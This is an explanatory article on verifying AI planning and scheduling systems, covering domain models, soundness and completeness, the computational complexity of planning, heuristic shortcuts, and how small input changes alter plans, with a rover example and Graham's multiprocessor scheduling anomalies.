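# Verifying AI planning and scheduling systems: worst-case complexity, sensitivity to inputs, testing and proof

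## What does a planning or scheduling system do, and what is there to verify?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a formal description of some part of the world, its current state and the user's goals, and searches for actions that lead from that state to the goals. A scheduler has a narrower job. It takes activities that have already been chosen and decides when each one happens and what machine, antenna or share of battery power it gets. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) dates the field to about 1966 and the need to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed for that robot in 1971, described actions in a way that is still common.

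AI planners are now used in logistics, robots and spacecraft, sometimes where nobody can read the plan before the machine acts on it. The people who depend on them want reasons to trust a plan before they see it.

### A rover, a rock and a camera

Suppose a rover is at its base and its operators on Earth want a picture of a rock. Five propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at any moment, describe everything relevant to the task: *at-base*, *at-rock*, *camera-warm*, *image-stored* and *image-sent*. A state is the set of propositions that are true at one time. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the rover can perform it, and effects, which are the propositions it makes true or false.

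| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive | at-base | at-rock | at-base, camera-warm |
| warm-up | none | camera-warm | none |
| take-image | at-rock, camera-warm | image-stored | none |
| send-data | image-stored | image-sent | image-stored |

Driving leaves the camera cold because the motors take the power that the heater needs. The four actions together form the domain model *D*. A planning task combines *D* with an initial state *s₀*, here {at-base}, and a set of goals *g*, here {image-sent}. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) writes the task as a triple ⟨s₀, g, D⟩. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, meaning that all its preconditions are true in *s*. Performing it produces the new state (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*), where add and del are the last two columns of the table. Propositions in neither add(*a*) nor del(*a*) stay the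 same.

A plan is a sequence of actions. Each action must be applicable in the state left by the previous one, and the final state must contain every goal. The sequence drive, warm-up, take-image, send-data is a plan. Drive changes the state from {at-base} to {at-rock}, warm-up adds camera-warm, take-image adds image-stored, and send-data replaces image-stored with image-sent, which is the goal. Swapping the first two actions makes the sequence fail, because driving cools the camera again, which makes take-image inapplicable.

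The same ordering problems arise on real rovers, on a larger scale. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes tests of the on-board planner for NASA's Perseverance rover. The planner has to bring devices up to temperature before an activity uses them and make sure that pictures meant to follow a drive are taken after it.

### Time, resources and schedules

The rover task belongs to classical planning, which simplifies the problem by assuming that the planner knows the initial state completely, every action has exactly one outcome, and only actions change the world. Smith, Frank and Jónsson, in *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling*, list what these assumptions leave out: how long actions take, what fuel or power they use, uncertainty of any kind, deadlines, and any aim beyond reaching the goals. Temporal planning gives actions durations and lets them overlap. Numeric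 planning adds quantities such as battery charge. The standard input language for classical planners, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), has gained features for both, and *SmartPM* (2018) describes a version with numerical expressions and a metric for comparing plans.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the drive takes 60 minutes, warming the camera 20, taking the picture 5 and sending it 15. The motors draw 100 watts, the heater draws 60, and the battery can supply 150. The heater and motors cannot run together, so warming has to wait until the drive ends, and the makespan (the time from the start of the schedule to the end of its last activity) is 100 minutes. With a battery that could supply 160 watts, the rover could warm the camera during the last 20 minutes of the drive and finish in 80 minutes. The classical model could not express a power limit, and the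 rule that driving cools the camera was a crude substitute for one.

If the operators supply the four activities and want only start times, the job is scheduling. Smith, Frank and Jónsson object to the view that scheduling is planning with the interesting part removed. A scheduler may have to choose among machines with different costs or decide whether an optional set-up step, such as calibrating a camera, is necessary. It also nearly always has to find a good schedule, since a legal one is easy to find by stretching the work out. They argue that a scheduler faces a small, fixed set of choices, whereas in planning one choice creates the need for others, and the number of actions in the plan isn't known at the start. Many practical problems lie somewhere in between. Perseverance's "planner" is mostly a scheduler by this definition, since operators supply the activities, but it also decides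 when to heat devices and when the rover sleeps.

### From the model to the machine

Several steps lie between what engineers intend and what a rover does, and any of them can fail even if the others work. Engineers write the domain model. A search program takes the model, an initial state and goals, and produces a plan. An executive, usually a separate program, carries out the plan and reports on its progress.

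In *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (2010), Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, who built checks around a planner for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter, distinguish between verifying the domain model, the search program, the finished plan and its execution. The domain model must permit no plan that breaks a stated rule, such as one that uses a cold camera. The search program must behave as its designers claim on any task it receives, and developers mostly relied on testing to check this. Checking one finished plan against the rules is much easier than showing that the program that produced it is correct. Execution needs its own checks because a valid plan can still fail when the environment disturbs it in ways that nobody could model.

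The links are not always this easy to separate. On Mars Express, consecutive maintenance periods had to be two to five orbits apart, and the developers had put that rule in the code of a specialised solver instead of the domain model. Verifying the model alone could not have shown whether plans obeyed the rule.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that separates the checks more strictly. Its agent plays the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark games by writing a model of each game and planning with it. One helper program tests whether the model reproduces what the agent has already observed. Another tests whether the planner can reach the end of levels the agent has already solved. A third executes the plan, compares the predicted screen with the real one after each step, and stops at the first mismatch. But the agent also has direct access to the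 game and can bypass this third program, which checks only the actions sent through it.

Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is what people need. Usage varies. Cesta and colleagues count meeting the stated requirements as verification, while Parjan and Gaines put both the requirements and the goals behind them under validation. If the specification requires a warm camera for every picture, verification can show that no plan breaks the rule. But if nobody wrote down that the camera must never point at the sun, a fully verified rover can still ruin its camera, and only validation could catch the omission.

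### What counts as a correct planner

A planner is sound if every plan it outputs is valid under the domain model. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never outputs anything is sound. A planner is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. It is optimal if the plan it returns is the best by a stated measure, such as number of actions, energy use or makespan. The four-action rover plan is optimal by number of actions, because the goal requires all four. A plan that warms the camera both before and after the drive is valid but wasteful.

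Termination means that the search stops on every input, including tasks that have no plan. The action warm-up has no preconditions, so a search that always tries it first will keep adding it to the plan forever. Recording the states already visited prevents this, because five propositions allow only 2⁵ = 32 states, of which the rover can reach seven. Richer languages can describe infinitely many states. For these, as Aiello and Georgievski explain, there may be a procedure that stops whenever a plan exists but can run forever when none does.

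None of these definitions sets a time limit, so a planner can be sound and complete in the mathematical sense and still routinely fail to produce a plan in time. In practice, missions require convergence, which means that the planner must return a plan within its time limit. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes two ways in which the planner that NASA flew on its Deep Space 1 probe could fail. It could produce no plan in time or produce an incorrect one, and either failure could have endangered the spacecraft.

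They give a condition that would rule out the second kind of failure. A planner's plans are correct if the domain model entails the requirements, so that every plan valid under the model also meets them, and if the planner enforces the model. Soundness guarantees only that the planner enforces the model. They add that the requirements themselves need checking for errors and gaps.

### A sound planner with a wrong model

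An engineer could easily leave out the table entry specifying that driving makes *camera-warm* false. Without that entry, warm-up, drive, take-image, send-data is a valid plan under the model, and a sound planner may return it. On Mars, the camera would be cold when the rover reached the rock, and the rover would operate it anyway. The search program would have made no mistake, and a checker that uses the same model would approve the plan.

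Tests can also miss this error. Both orders now count as valid and both have four actions, so which one the planner returns depends on how it breaks ties. If it puts driving first, every test passes, and the fault goes unnoticed until a change in the task makes the planner return the other order.

Cesta and colleagues describe such plans as correct with respect to the model "but of no use in the real world", and following one could also damage the machine. *Bridging Engineering and AI Planning through Model-Based Knowledge Transformation* (2025) notes that even well-structured models contain redundancies and inconsistencies, particularly where engineers have few tools for checking them. The initial state can also be wrong. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robotic manipulation, reports that a robot's plan can pass verification even though it depends on out-of-date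 perception or on a movement that the geometry of the scene makes impossible.

One way to test a model is to check it against plans that are known to work. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) does this with domain models written by a language model. If an action in a good plan is not applicable, the model may have a wrong precondition for that action or lack an effect of an earlier one. If the plan runs to its end but misses the goal, some effect is probably wrong or missing. The method helps find models that forbid too much, but it would not find the rover's missing entry, because the faulty model accepts both the good plan and the bad one. To find that fault, someone has to try a plan that should fail, which requires suspecting what the engineer forgot.

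### Why passing tests is weak evidence

Even with a perfect model, two difficulties stand between a set of passed tests and confidence in the next plan.

The first is that the search must be cut short. Each new proposition doubles the number of conceivable states. In an example from *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), a person has *n* parcels to carry home from the post office, and since each parcel may be in either place, there are at least 2ⁿ states. Fifty on-off switches on a spacecraft give about 10¹⁵. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible instances of a single action, loading a container onto a truck, when there are 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. No program can look through all the combinations, so practical planners use time limits and rules of thumb. Success on one task does not guarantee success on another because, as Smith, Feather and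 Muscettola conclude, there will always be inputs for which a plan exists but the planner cannot find it in time.

The second difficulty is that the output may change abruptly between tested inputs. Engineers usually infer that a system that responds correctly at two settings will also respond correctly at the settings in between. Reinholtz and Patel (2008) write in *Testing autonomous systems for deep space exploration* that this inference holds for most inputs to a planner or scheduler, because a small change in the input makes a small change in the output. It fails in regions they call transition zones, where a small change in the input produces a radically different output.

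The rover has such a zone. Suppose the orbiter that relays its data is overhead until minute 100. The schedule just fits with a 60-minute drive, but with a 61-minute drive the picture misses the pass, and a scheduler that must deliver something today may drop the rock and send the rover to a different target. Tests with drives of 40 and 50 minutes are decent evidence about 45, but tests at 50 and 70 are poor evidence about 61 because the jump lies between them. Reinholtz and Patel expect failures to cluster in these zones because boundary conditions, a familiar source of bugs, arise more often there, and because the rest of the spacecraft takes the unusual plans that result as inputs and has to work outside its normal range of use.

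## Why can no planner be quick on every input, and what do planners give up?

A large number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. Fifty names can be arranged in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ different orders, yet a computer alphabetises them almost instantly because it doesn't have to check each order. Planning tasks also have enormous numbers of states, and in many particular domains a similar shortcut avoids examining them all. Planning in general almost certainly has no such shortcut, for reasons that come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a problem requires.

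### NP-hard, PSPACE-complete and undecidable

Complexity theorists usually judge a program by its worst case, the longest time it takes on any input of size *n*. They call a problem tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning the worst case grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, counts as intractable. For *n* = 50, *n*³ is 125,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵. The class P contains the tractable yes-or-no problems.

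NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Rintanen (2016), in *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling*, gives the example of colouring the nodes of a network red, green or blue so that no two linked nodes match. A finished colouring is quick to check, but finding one may take a long search. A problem is NP-hard if a program can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

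PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. It includes all of NP, since a program can try every short proof in turn and reuse the same memory. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Rintanen observes that in practice programs solve many NP-complete problems effectively by using good heuristics to guess a solution, but a polynomial number of guesses isn't enough for PSPACE-complete problems. Here too the theory rests on an assumption, because nobody has proved even that P ≠ PSPACE.

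For an undecidable problem, no program can always stop and give the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has. This result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. The standard example is the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish.

### Where scheduling and planning fall

In job-shop scheduling, each job is a series of steps that need particular machines in a fixed order, and each machine can work on only one job at a time. A schedule always exists, because the jobs can run one after another. The hard question is whether there is one with a makespan (the time needed to finish all the jobs) of at most *k*. This problem is in NP because a proposed schedule is easy to check, and Helmert (2006) notes in *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice* that three machines are enough to make it NP-complete. According to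 Rintanen, most practical scheduling problems are NP-complete, and the harder ones usually involve uncertainty. For example, the general problem is PSPACE-complete if the scheduler does not know which resources will be available.

Planning with true-or-false propositions, as in the rover task, is PSPACE-complete. Bylander (1994) proved this in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* and found that few restrictions make the problem easier. It stays PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions, both positive, and at most two effects, which is fewer than the three effects of the rover's *drive* action.

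If actions can only make propositions true, the problem drops to NP-complete. Each useful action then adds at least one proposition, so no plan needs more actions than there are propositions. The problem becomes polynomial if the preconditions are also all positive, or if actions have no preconditions. It is also polynomial if every action has only positive preconditions and a single effect, as in a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a classic block-stacking exercise. Real domain models rarely fit any of these cases. The rover's does not, because driving makes propositions false and has several effects.

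Nobody knows whether planning is in NP when each action has one precondition and one effect, positive or negative. It would be if the shortest plans always had polynomial length. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports a computer search for the longest of these shortest plans. With five propositions, no task needs more than 29 actions. With six, the maximum is 39, and that calculation took about two weeks on one processor core. Plan length seems to grow slowly, but these results don't settle whether the problem is in NP.

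Actions with durations can make planning harder. Rintanen showed in 2007 that temporal planning in its general form is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory required can grow exponentially. The state of a temporal task includes an agenda of future events, such as an oven reaching its temperature in ten minutes, and overlapping actions can fill this agenda with exponentially many entries. If the agenda has to stay small, a state fits in polynomial memory and the problem returns to PSPACE.

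With unbounded whole numbers, planning becomes undecidable. Rintanen explains why using two integers, each written in binary and treated as a stack of zeros and ones. Doubling the integer puts a zero on top, adding 1 turns that zero into a one, testing whether the number is even reads the top digit, and halving removes it. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has an unlimited tape as its memory. Two stacks can store that tape, one for each side of the machine's reading head. Actions that perform these operations can therefore imitate any program, and a planner that could always determine whether a plan exists would solve the halting problem. Bounded numbers, such as a battery charge in whole per cent from 0 to 100, add nothing to the complexity class.

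### Why propositional planning reaches PSPACE

The first half of Bylander's proof shows that polynomial memory is enough. A shortest plan for a task with *n* propositions never visits any of the 2ⁿ states twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To find out whether state *t* is reachable from state *s* within 2ⁿ steps, a program can try every possible midpoint *m* and check whether *m* is reachable from *s*, and *t* from *m*, each within half as many steps. It checks each half the same way, halving again until only single steps remain. The program never stores the whole plan, only the two ends and the midpoint at each of *n* levels.

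For a spacecraft with 50 on-off switches, the program stores 50 levels of 150 bits each, or less than a kilobyte. But each level tries up to 2⁵⁰ midpoints and solves two subproblems for each, so the worst case is (2 × 2⁵⁰)⁵⁰ = 2²⁵⁵⁰ single-step checks, or about 10⁷⁶⁷. That is too slow for practical use, so the program serves only to show that the problem is in PSPACE.

The other half shows that planning is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Bylander turns any Turing machine with limited memory into a planning task. One set of propositions records which symbol is in each cell of the tape, and another records the machine's internal state and head position. Each move of the machine becomes three actions: one marks the move as under way, one replaces the symbol, and one shifts the head and updates the internal state. A plan for the goal "the machine accepts" exists exactly when the machine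 accepts its input. The number of actions grows only polynomially, so a fast general planner could solve any problem in PSPACE quickly.

### A small task with a very long plan

A binary counter shows how a short description can require a long plan. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *Limits for Compact Representations of Plans*, build one from *n* propositions, *x₁* to *xₙ*, which stand for the digits of a binary number, with *x₁* as the lowest. There are *n* actions, and their preconditions can require propositions to be false as well as true. Action *aᵢ* applies when digit *i* is 0 and all the lower digits are 1. It adds one to the number by setting digit *i* to 1 and the lower digits to 0.

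Take three digits, all 0 at the start, with the goal that all are 1. The only plan is

*a₁, a₂, a₁, a₃, a₁, a₂, a₁*

and it takes the counter through 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. That is seven steps, or 2³ − 1. There is no shortcut, because in each state the lowest 0 determines the one applicable action. With *n* digits the plan has 2ⁿ − 1 steps. A counter with 50 digits needs only 50 actions in its domain model, but a planner that printed a million steps a second would take about 36 years to write out the plan.

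This task requires no search, since the planner never has a choice. It takes time only because the plan is long. Limiting each action to a single effect would not help. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2012) describes a counter that changes one digit at a time and still passes through all the states.

Asking a planner for only the next action doesn't avoid the cost either, as Bäckström and Jonsson show in the 2011 paper. They turn a logical formula into a planning task that always has a plan. The first action must commit the plan either to showing that some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula or to showing that none does. In the second case, a counter then steps through every assignment. A planner that could always name a correct first action in polynomial time could therefore decide in polynomial time whether any such formula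 is satisfiable, an NP-complete problem. They also prove that, unless NP equals PSPACE, some solvable tasks have no plan with a short description that a program could step through efficiently and verify in polynomial time. This limits how short certificates (data that let a simpler program confirm an answer) can be.

### What follows from these results

No complete planner can finish on every input within a time limit that is a fixed polynomial in the length of the task description. If the planner has to write out its plan, the counter proves this without any unproved assumption. If it only has to report whether a plan exists, the claim depends on P ≠ PSPACE. If all the tasks have short plans, as when actions only make propositions true, the claim depends on P ≠ NP.

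So a sound planner that always stops in polynomial time must sometimes return nothing when a plan exists. Neither faster processors nor better search algorithms change this. Even polynomial time can be long. In a further paper, Bäckström and Jonsson examine restricted classes of propositional planning. They find that each class is either tractable or requires time exponential in the number of variables or actions, unless a widely held assumption about the difficulty of satisfying formulas is false.

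The theorems concern the set of all tasks that a language can express, so a particular domain that uses only a small part of the language may still have a fast method. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with task size. If a rover never has more than 30 activities a day, its tasks form a finite set and the theorems don't strictly apply, although that set can still be far too large to search.

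Even a proof that a domain is tractable may be of little practical use. Helmert analysed a machine-shop domain in which a program can find optimal plans in polynomial time, but the running time of his method grows roughly as *n* to the power 614,400.

### How hard are ordinary tasks?

In his thesis, Helmert worked out the complexity of the domains in the first four International Planning Competitions, a series that began in 1998 and supplies most of the standard test problems. Many of these domains are transport problems, in which vehicles carry things across a map. A simple program can find a plan for these in polynomial time if fuel is unlimited, but finding any plan is NP-hard if fuel is limited. Finding a shortest plan is hard in either case.

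His results for the other domains vary widely. In a domain about restoring power after a fault, a program can find optimal plans in polynomial time. In one about satellites taking pictures, a greedy method uses six actions per picture: switch on the instrument, point it at a calibration target, calibrate, turn to the object, take the picture, and switch off. An optimal plan needs at least one action per picture, so the greedy plan is at most six times as long. Better approximations exist, but no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP. In a domain called Promela, where the planner looks for a deadlock among communicating processes, some tasks have exponentially long shortest plans, but the two families of tasks that the competition used were easy.

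Helmert explains why random tasks have been disappointing as a sample, even though they seem fairer than hand-picked ones. In one study, Bylander found that a very simple method handles most random tasks. The method reports failure if some unmet goal is not an effect of any action, and otherwise keeps applying any action that increases the number of satisfied goals. Although this method is "good on average", it is useless for almost any real application.

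Rintanen's study concentrated on tasks near a phase transition. Random tasks with few actions almost never have plans, and tasks with many actions almost always do. The hardest tasks tend to lie in the narrow range where this changes. A planner that translates tasks into logical formulas far outperformed FF, a planner guided by heuristics, in that range, but FF usually won by a wide margin on the competition domains. Rintanen took this as evidence that the competition domains are unusually easy. Helmert replied that it might equally be evidence that random tasks don't resemble real ones, and thought the truth was somewhere in between. Either way, a planner's performance on one population of tasks is a poor predictor of its speed on another.

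Run times are also often heavy-tailed: a few tasks take so much longer than the rest that they largely determine the average. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, 999 take one second each and the last takes 12 days. The median is one second and the mean is about 17 minutes, and an engineer could not infer the 12-day run from either. A random sample of 100 of these tasks would miss the slow one nine times out of ten, and the engineer would then see every test finish in one second.

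### The shortcuts

Smith and colleagues compared planning with scheduling and reported that, as of 1999, planners that worked backwards from the goals without strong guidance could produce plans of about a dozen actions, while the best planners of a newer type were limited to fewer than about 50. Planners needed heuristics to produce longer plans, and most heuristics involve a trade-off.

**Heuristics that can overestimate.** The usual starting point is A*, a search method that keeps a queue of states it has reached but not yet explored. For each state *s*, it adds the cost so far, *g*(*s*), to an estimate of the remaining cost, *h*(*s*), then explores the state with the lowest total. If *h* is admissible, meaning it never overestimates, then when A* first takes a goal state from the queue, the plan that reached it is optimal.

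Some estimates come from a simplified task in which actions never make anything false. Suppose the rover is at its base with a warm camera. In the simplified task the camera stays warm during the drive, so the rover needs only three actions: drive, take-image and send-data. The real task needs a fourth, to warm the camera again. The length of the shortest simplified plan is therefore admissible, but Bylander's results imply that computing it is NP-hard. Planners such as FF instead use the length of a simplified plan they can find quickly. That plan may be longer than necessary, so the estimate may be too high and the planner can no longer guarantee an optimal plan. The planner is still complete if it only postpones unpromising states, but if it discards them to save time, it may discard the only route to the goal.

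**Weighted A\*** ranks states by *g*(*s*) + *w* × *h*(*s*), where *w* is greater than 1, so the search favours states that look close to the goal. Suppose state *u* has cost 2 so far and an estimated 8 remaining, while state *v* has cost 6 so far and an estimated 5 remaining. Ordinary A\* explores *u* first, because *u*'s total is 10 and *v*'s is 11. With *w* = 2, the totals are 18 and 16, so weighted A\* explores *v* first. If the true remaining costs are 8 from *u* and 6 from *v*, ordinary A\* returns a plan of cost 10, and weighted A\* returns one of cost 12.

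Weighted A* returns a plan that costs at most *w* times the optimum, provided that *h* is admissible and the search updates a state whenever it finds a cheaper way there. To see why, let *C* be the cost of an optimal plan. Until the search ends, the queue always contains some state *s* on an optimal path that the search has reached at the lowest possible cost. Since *h*(*s*) is at most the true remaining cost, *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*) is at most *C*, and so *g*(*s*) + *w* × *h*(*s*) is at most *w* × *C*. At a goal state the estimate is zero, so its total is the cost of the plan. The search takes a goal from the queue only when no other total is lower, so the plan costs at most *w* × *C*. With *w* = 1.5, if the best plan takes 100 minutes, the planner will return one that takes at most 150. Weighted A* is usually faster than A*, but it isn't guaranteed to be, and its worst-case running time is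 still exponential.

**Anytime search.** An anytime planner finds a first plan as quickly as it can, then spends the remaining time improving it, for instance by running weighted A* with *w* = 5, then 3, then 1. When time runs out, it returns the best plan so far, or nothing if it hasn't found one. The result depends on how much computation the planner completes in that time, so the same input may produce a different plan on a slower or busier processor, which makes test results harder to reproduce.

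**Local repair.** A planner can repair a plan that no longer works by changing only the part that fails. If a drive overruns by ten minutes, the planner can delay the later activities and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. This is often quick, and it keeps the plan familiar to the people who have to approve it. But moving activity A to make room for B may displace C, and finding room for C may displace A again, so the planner needs a limit on the number of repair steps. Failing to repair the plan does not prove that no plan exists, because a good one may share almost nothing with the old plan.

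**Limited horizons.** A planner can restrict itself to plans of at most *k* steps, or look only at the next hour. With a limit of three steps, it would find no plan for the four-action rover task. A planner that picks whatever looks best within its horizon may lead the machine into a state it cannot leave, such as the bottom of a slope that the rover lacks the charge to climb. Raising the limit after each failure restores completeness, but if no plan exists, the search continues until some other argument shows that it can stop.

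**Greedy placement.** A greedy scheduler takes activities one at a time, puts each in the first place that fits, and never moves it. List scheduling, which takes activities in order of priority, is the best-known form, and the scheduler on the Perseverance rover is also greedy. Suppose two half-hour transmissions share an antenna. The first can happen at any time in the next hour, and the second has to start immediately. If the scheduler places the flexible one first, it puts it at minute 0 and has no room for the other, even though both would fit if the flexible one started at minute 30. Greedy schedulers are attractive because they are fast. If the scheduler only has to check the gaps between earlier activities, *n* activities need about *n*² checks, so its running time can be bounded in advance.

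**Time-outs.** Nearly every planner in use has a time limit. The limit guarantees that the program stops, but if it stops without a plan, the user cannot tell whether no plan exists or the planner needed more time. For this reason, Helmert calls planners with exponential running times "practically incomplete", even when they are complete in theory.

The table applies to tasks with finitely many states and assumes that each program enforces every rule in the domain model.

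| Method | Sound | Complete | Optimal | Terminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* with an admissible heuristic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Search with a heuristic that can overestimate | yes | yes, unless it discards states | no | yes |
| Weighted A* | yes | yes | within a factor of *w* | yes |
| Anytime search | yes | only if it runs to the end | only if it runs to the end | yes |
| Local repair | yes, if it checks the result | no | no | only with a step limit |
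| Limited horizon | yes, for plans that reach the goals | no | only among plans within the horizon | yes |
| Greedy placement | yes | no | no | yes, in polynomial time |
| Time-out added to any search | as before | no | only if the search finishes first | yes |

All the shortcuts in the table preserve soundness. They lead to late, missing or poor plans, but do not by themselves lead to invalid ones. Approximating the physics is different because, as Rintanen warns, small errors can accumulate until the plan fails when planning involves continuously changing quantities.

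### Does the worst case matter in practice?

Many practitioners regard worst-case results as irrelevant, with good reason. Helmert points out that worst-case complexity is a poor way to rank planners. Planners that translate tasks into logic can take doubly exponential time on tasks that breadth-first search solves in exponential time, yet in 2006 they were the state of the art for optimal planning, and nobody would have seriously used breadth-first search. Rintanen adds that schedules always have polynomial length and plans often do, which puts many real tasks in NP. He also notes that finding some plan is often trivial when resources are plentiful. Bäckström and Jonsson agree that people do not usually expect a robot or a factory to need an exponentially long plan.

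This evidence covers only tasks that people have tried. Engineers choose the tasks in a test suite, but a deployed planner's tasks depend on the weather, worn parts, faults and that day's requests. Helmert's result on fuel in the transport domains suggests how such conditions could change the difficulty. His explanation is that a tight limit on movement rules out long plans, so finding any plan becomes much like finding an optimal one. The theorem covers those domains and not rovers, but the explanation seems likely to apply more widely. For example, a spacecraft with a failing battery urgently needs a new plan, and the power shortage may make one harder to find.

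Developers also tune their heuristics on the standard problems. Helmert calls evaluating a planner on the problems used to tune it "clearly a dangerous practice", although he notes that FF and similar planners also did well on domains that appeared later.

The worst-case theorems mean that a planner's speed on past inputs doesn't guarantee its speed on the next one unless something is known about the domain, though they don't show that a hard input will ever arrive. A proof can sometimes supply that knowledge. Helmert's proof for the power-restoration domain covers every network the domain can describe, including those nobody has tested, but it depends on each switch connecting at most two lines. If an engineer extends the model to allow switches with more connections, deciding whether a plan of a given length exists becomes NP-complete.

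## How far can a small change in the input change the plan?

Worst-case theorems concern the hardest task of each size, but an engineer who has seen a planner succeed on one task wants to know what it will do on a task that is almost the same. Input sensitivity, also called brittleness, is the degree to which a small change in the input changes the output. Such a change may alter the plan's structure (which actions it contains and when they happen) or its quality (such as its makespan or energy use), or it may make the planner take far longer to find a plan. Each of these effects can occur without the others. People may have to review a restructured plan again, a worse plan wastes resources, and a late plan may be useless.

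### Near ties

Even a planner that always returns an optimal plan can switch abruptly to a very different plan when its input changes slightly. Suppose the rover can reach its rock across a patch of sand in 60 minutes or around it in 61. The planner chooses to cross the sand. If new pictures raise the estimate for the crossing to 62 minutes, the planner chooses the detour, and every driving command in the plan changes, even though the best plan takes only one minute longer than before.

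The same argument works for any set of plans. Suppose a change in the input moves the cost of every plan by at most ε and doesn't affect which plans are valid. The old best plan now costs at most ε more than before, so the optimal cost can't have risen by more than ε. No plan became cheaper by more than ε, so the optimal cost can't have fallen by more than ε. Keeping the old plan would therefore cost at most 2ε more than switching to the new best one. When plans are nearly tied, an exact optimiser can change the structure of the plan completely for almost no gain in quality.

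The argument fails if the change makes the old plan invalid. When the orbiter sets at minute 100, one extra minute of driving can make the rover miss the whole transmission, and no small ε bounds that loss.

When two states have nearly equal scores, a small change in an estimate can also make a planner that gives up optimality return a worse plan. In the earlier example of weighted A\* with *w* = 2, state *v* scored 16 and led to a plan of cost 12, while state *u*, with cost 2 so far, led to one of cost 10. Suppose one more step from either state reaches the goal. If the estimate for *u* is 6.9, *u* scores 15.8, so the search explores it first and the planner returns the cheaper plan. If the estimate is 7.1, *u* scores 16.2, so the search explores *v* first and the plan costs 12. A change of 0.2 in one estimate raises the plan's cost by 20%, which is well within the guaranteed factor of 2.

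### Graham's nine tasks

Greedy schedulers can produce a worse schedule because the problem became easier. The standard example comes from the mathematician Ronald Graham, who published two papers on such anomalies. The first, *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966), defines the scheduling rule. Several identical processors, which could equally be antennas or repair crews, share a list of tasks. Whenever a processor is free, it starts the first task on the list that no processor has started and whose predecessors have all finished. If two processors are free at once, the lower-numbered one chooses first. Once a processor starts a task, it finishes it.

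The example usually associated with *Bounds on Multiprocessing Timing Anomalies* (Graham, 1969) has nine tasks and three processors. In list order, the tasks take 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 minutes. Task 1 must finish before task 9 starts, and task 4 must finish before tasks 5, 6, 7 and 8 start.

At minute 0 the processors start tasks 1, 2 and 3. Tasks 2 and 3 finish at minute 2. Processor 2 starts task 4, and processor 3 stays idle because nothing else is ready. Task 1 finishes at minute 3. Tasks 5 to 8 can't start until task 4 finishes, so processor 1 starts task 9, the only one ready. Task 4 finishes at minute 4, and processors 2 and 3 run tasks 5 and 6 until minute 8, then tasks 7 and 8 until minute 12, when task 9 also finishes. No schedule could be shorter, because tasks 1 and 9 must run one after the other and together take 12 minutes.

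Now make the problem easier in three different ways, always starting from the original.

If every task is shortened by one minute, tasks 1 and 4 both finish at minute 2, so tasks 5 to 9 all become ready together. The three processors take the first three on the list, tasks 5, 6 and 7, and finish them at minute 5. Tasks 8 and 9 can't start until then, and task 9, which now takes 8 minutes, finishes at minute 13.

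**With a fourth processor**, task 4 can start at minute 0, so tasks 5, 6 and 7 start at minute 2. When processor 1 finishes task 1 at minute 3, it takes task 8, which comes before task 9 on the list. Task 9 has to wait until minute 6 and finishes at minute 15.

**Tasks 5 and 6 no longer have to wait for task 4.** Processor 3 starts task 5 at minute 2 instead of idling. Processor 1 starts task 6 at minute 3, processor 2 starts task 7 at minute 4, and processor 3 starts task 8 at minute 6. Processor 1 is the next to become free, at minute 7, and starts task 9, which finishes at minute 16.

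| Task | Original | Shorter tasks | Fourth processor | Fewer constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| 2 | 0–2 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| 3 | 0–2 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| 4 | 2–4 | 1–2 | 0–2 | 2–4 |
| 5 | 4–8 | 2–5 | 2–6 | 2–6 |
| 6 | 4–8 | 2–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
| 7 | 8–12 | 2–5 | 2–6 | 4–8 |
| 8 | 8–12 | 5–8 | 3–7 | 6–10 |
| 9 | 3–12 | 5–13 | 6–15 | 7–16 |
| **Makespan** | **12** | **13** | **15** | **16** |
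| Best possible | 12 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

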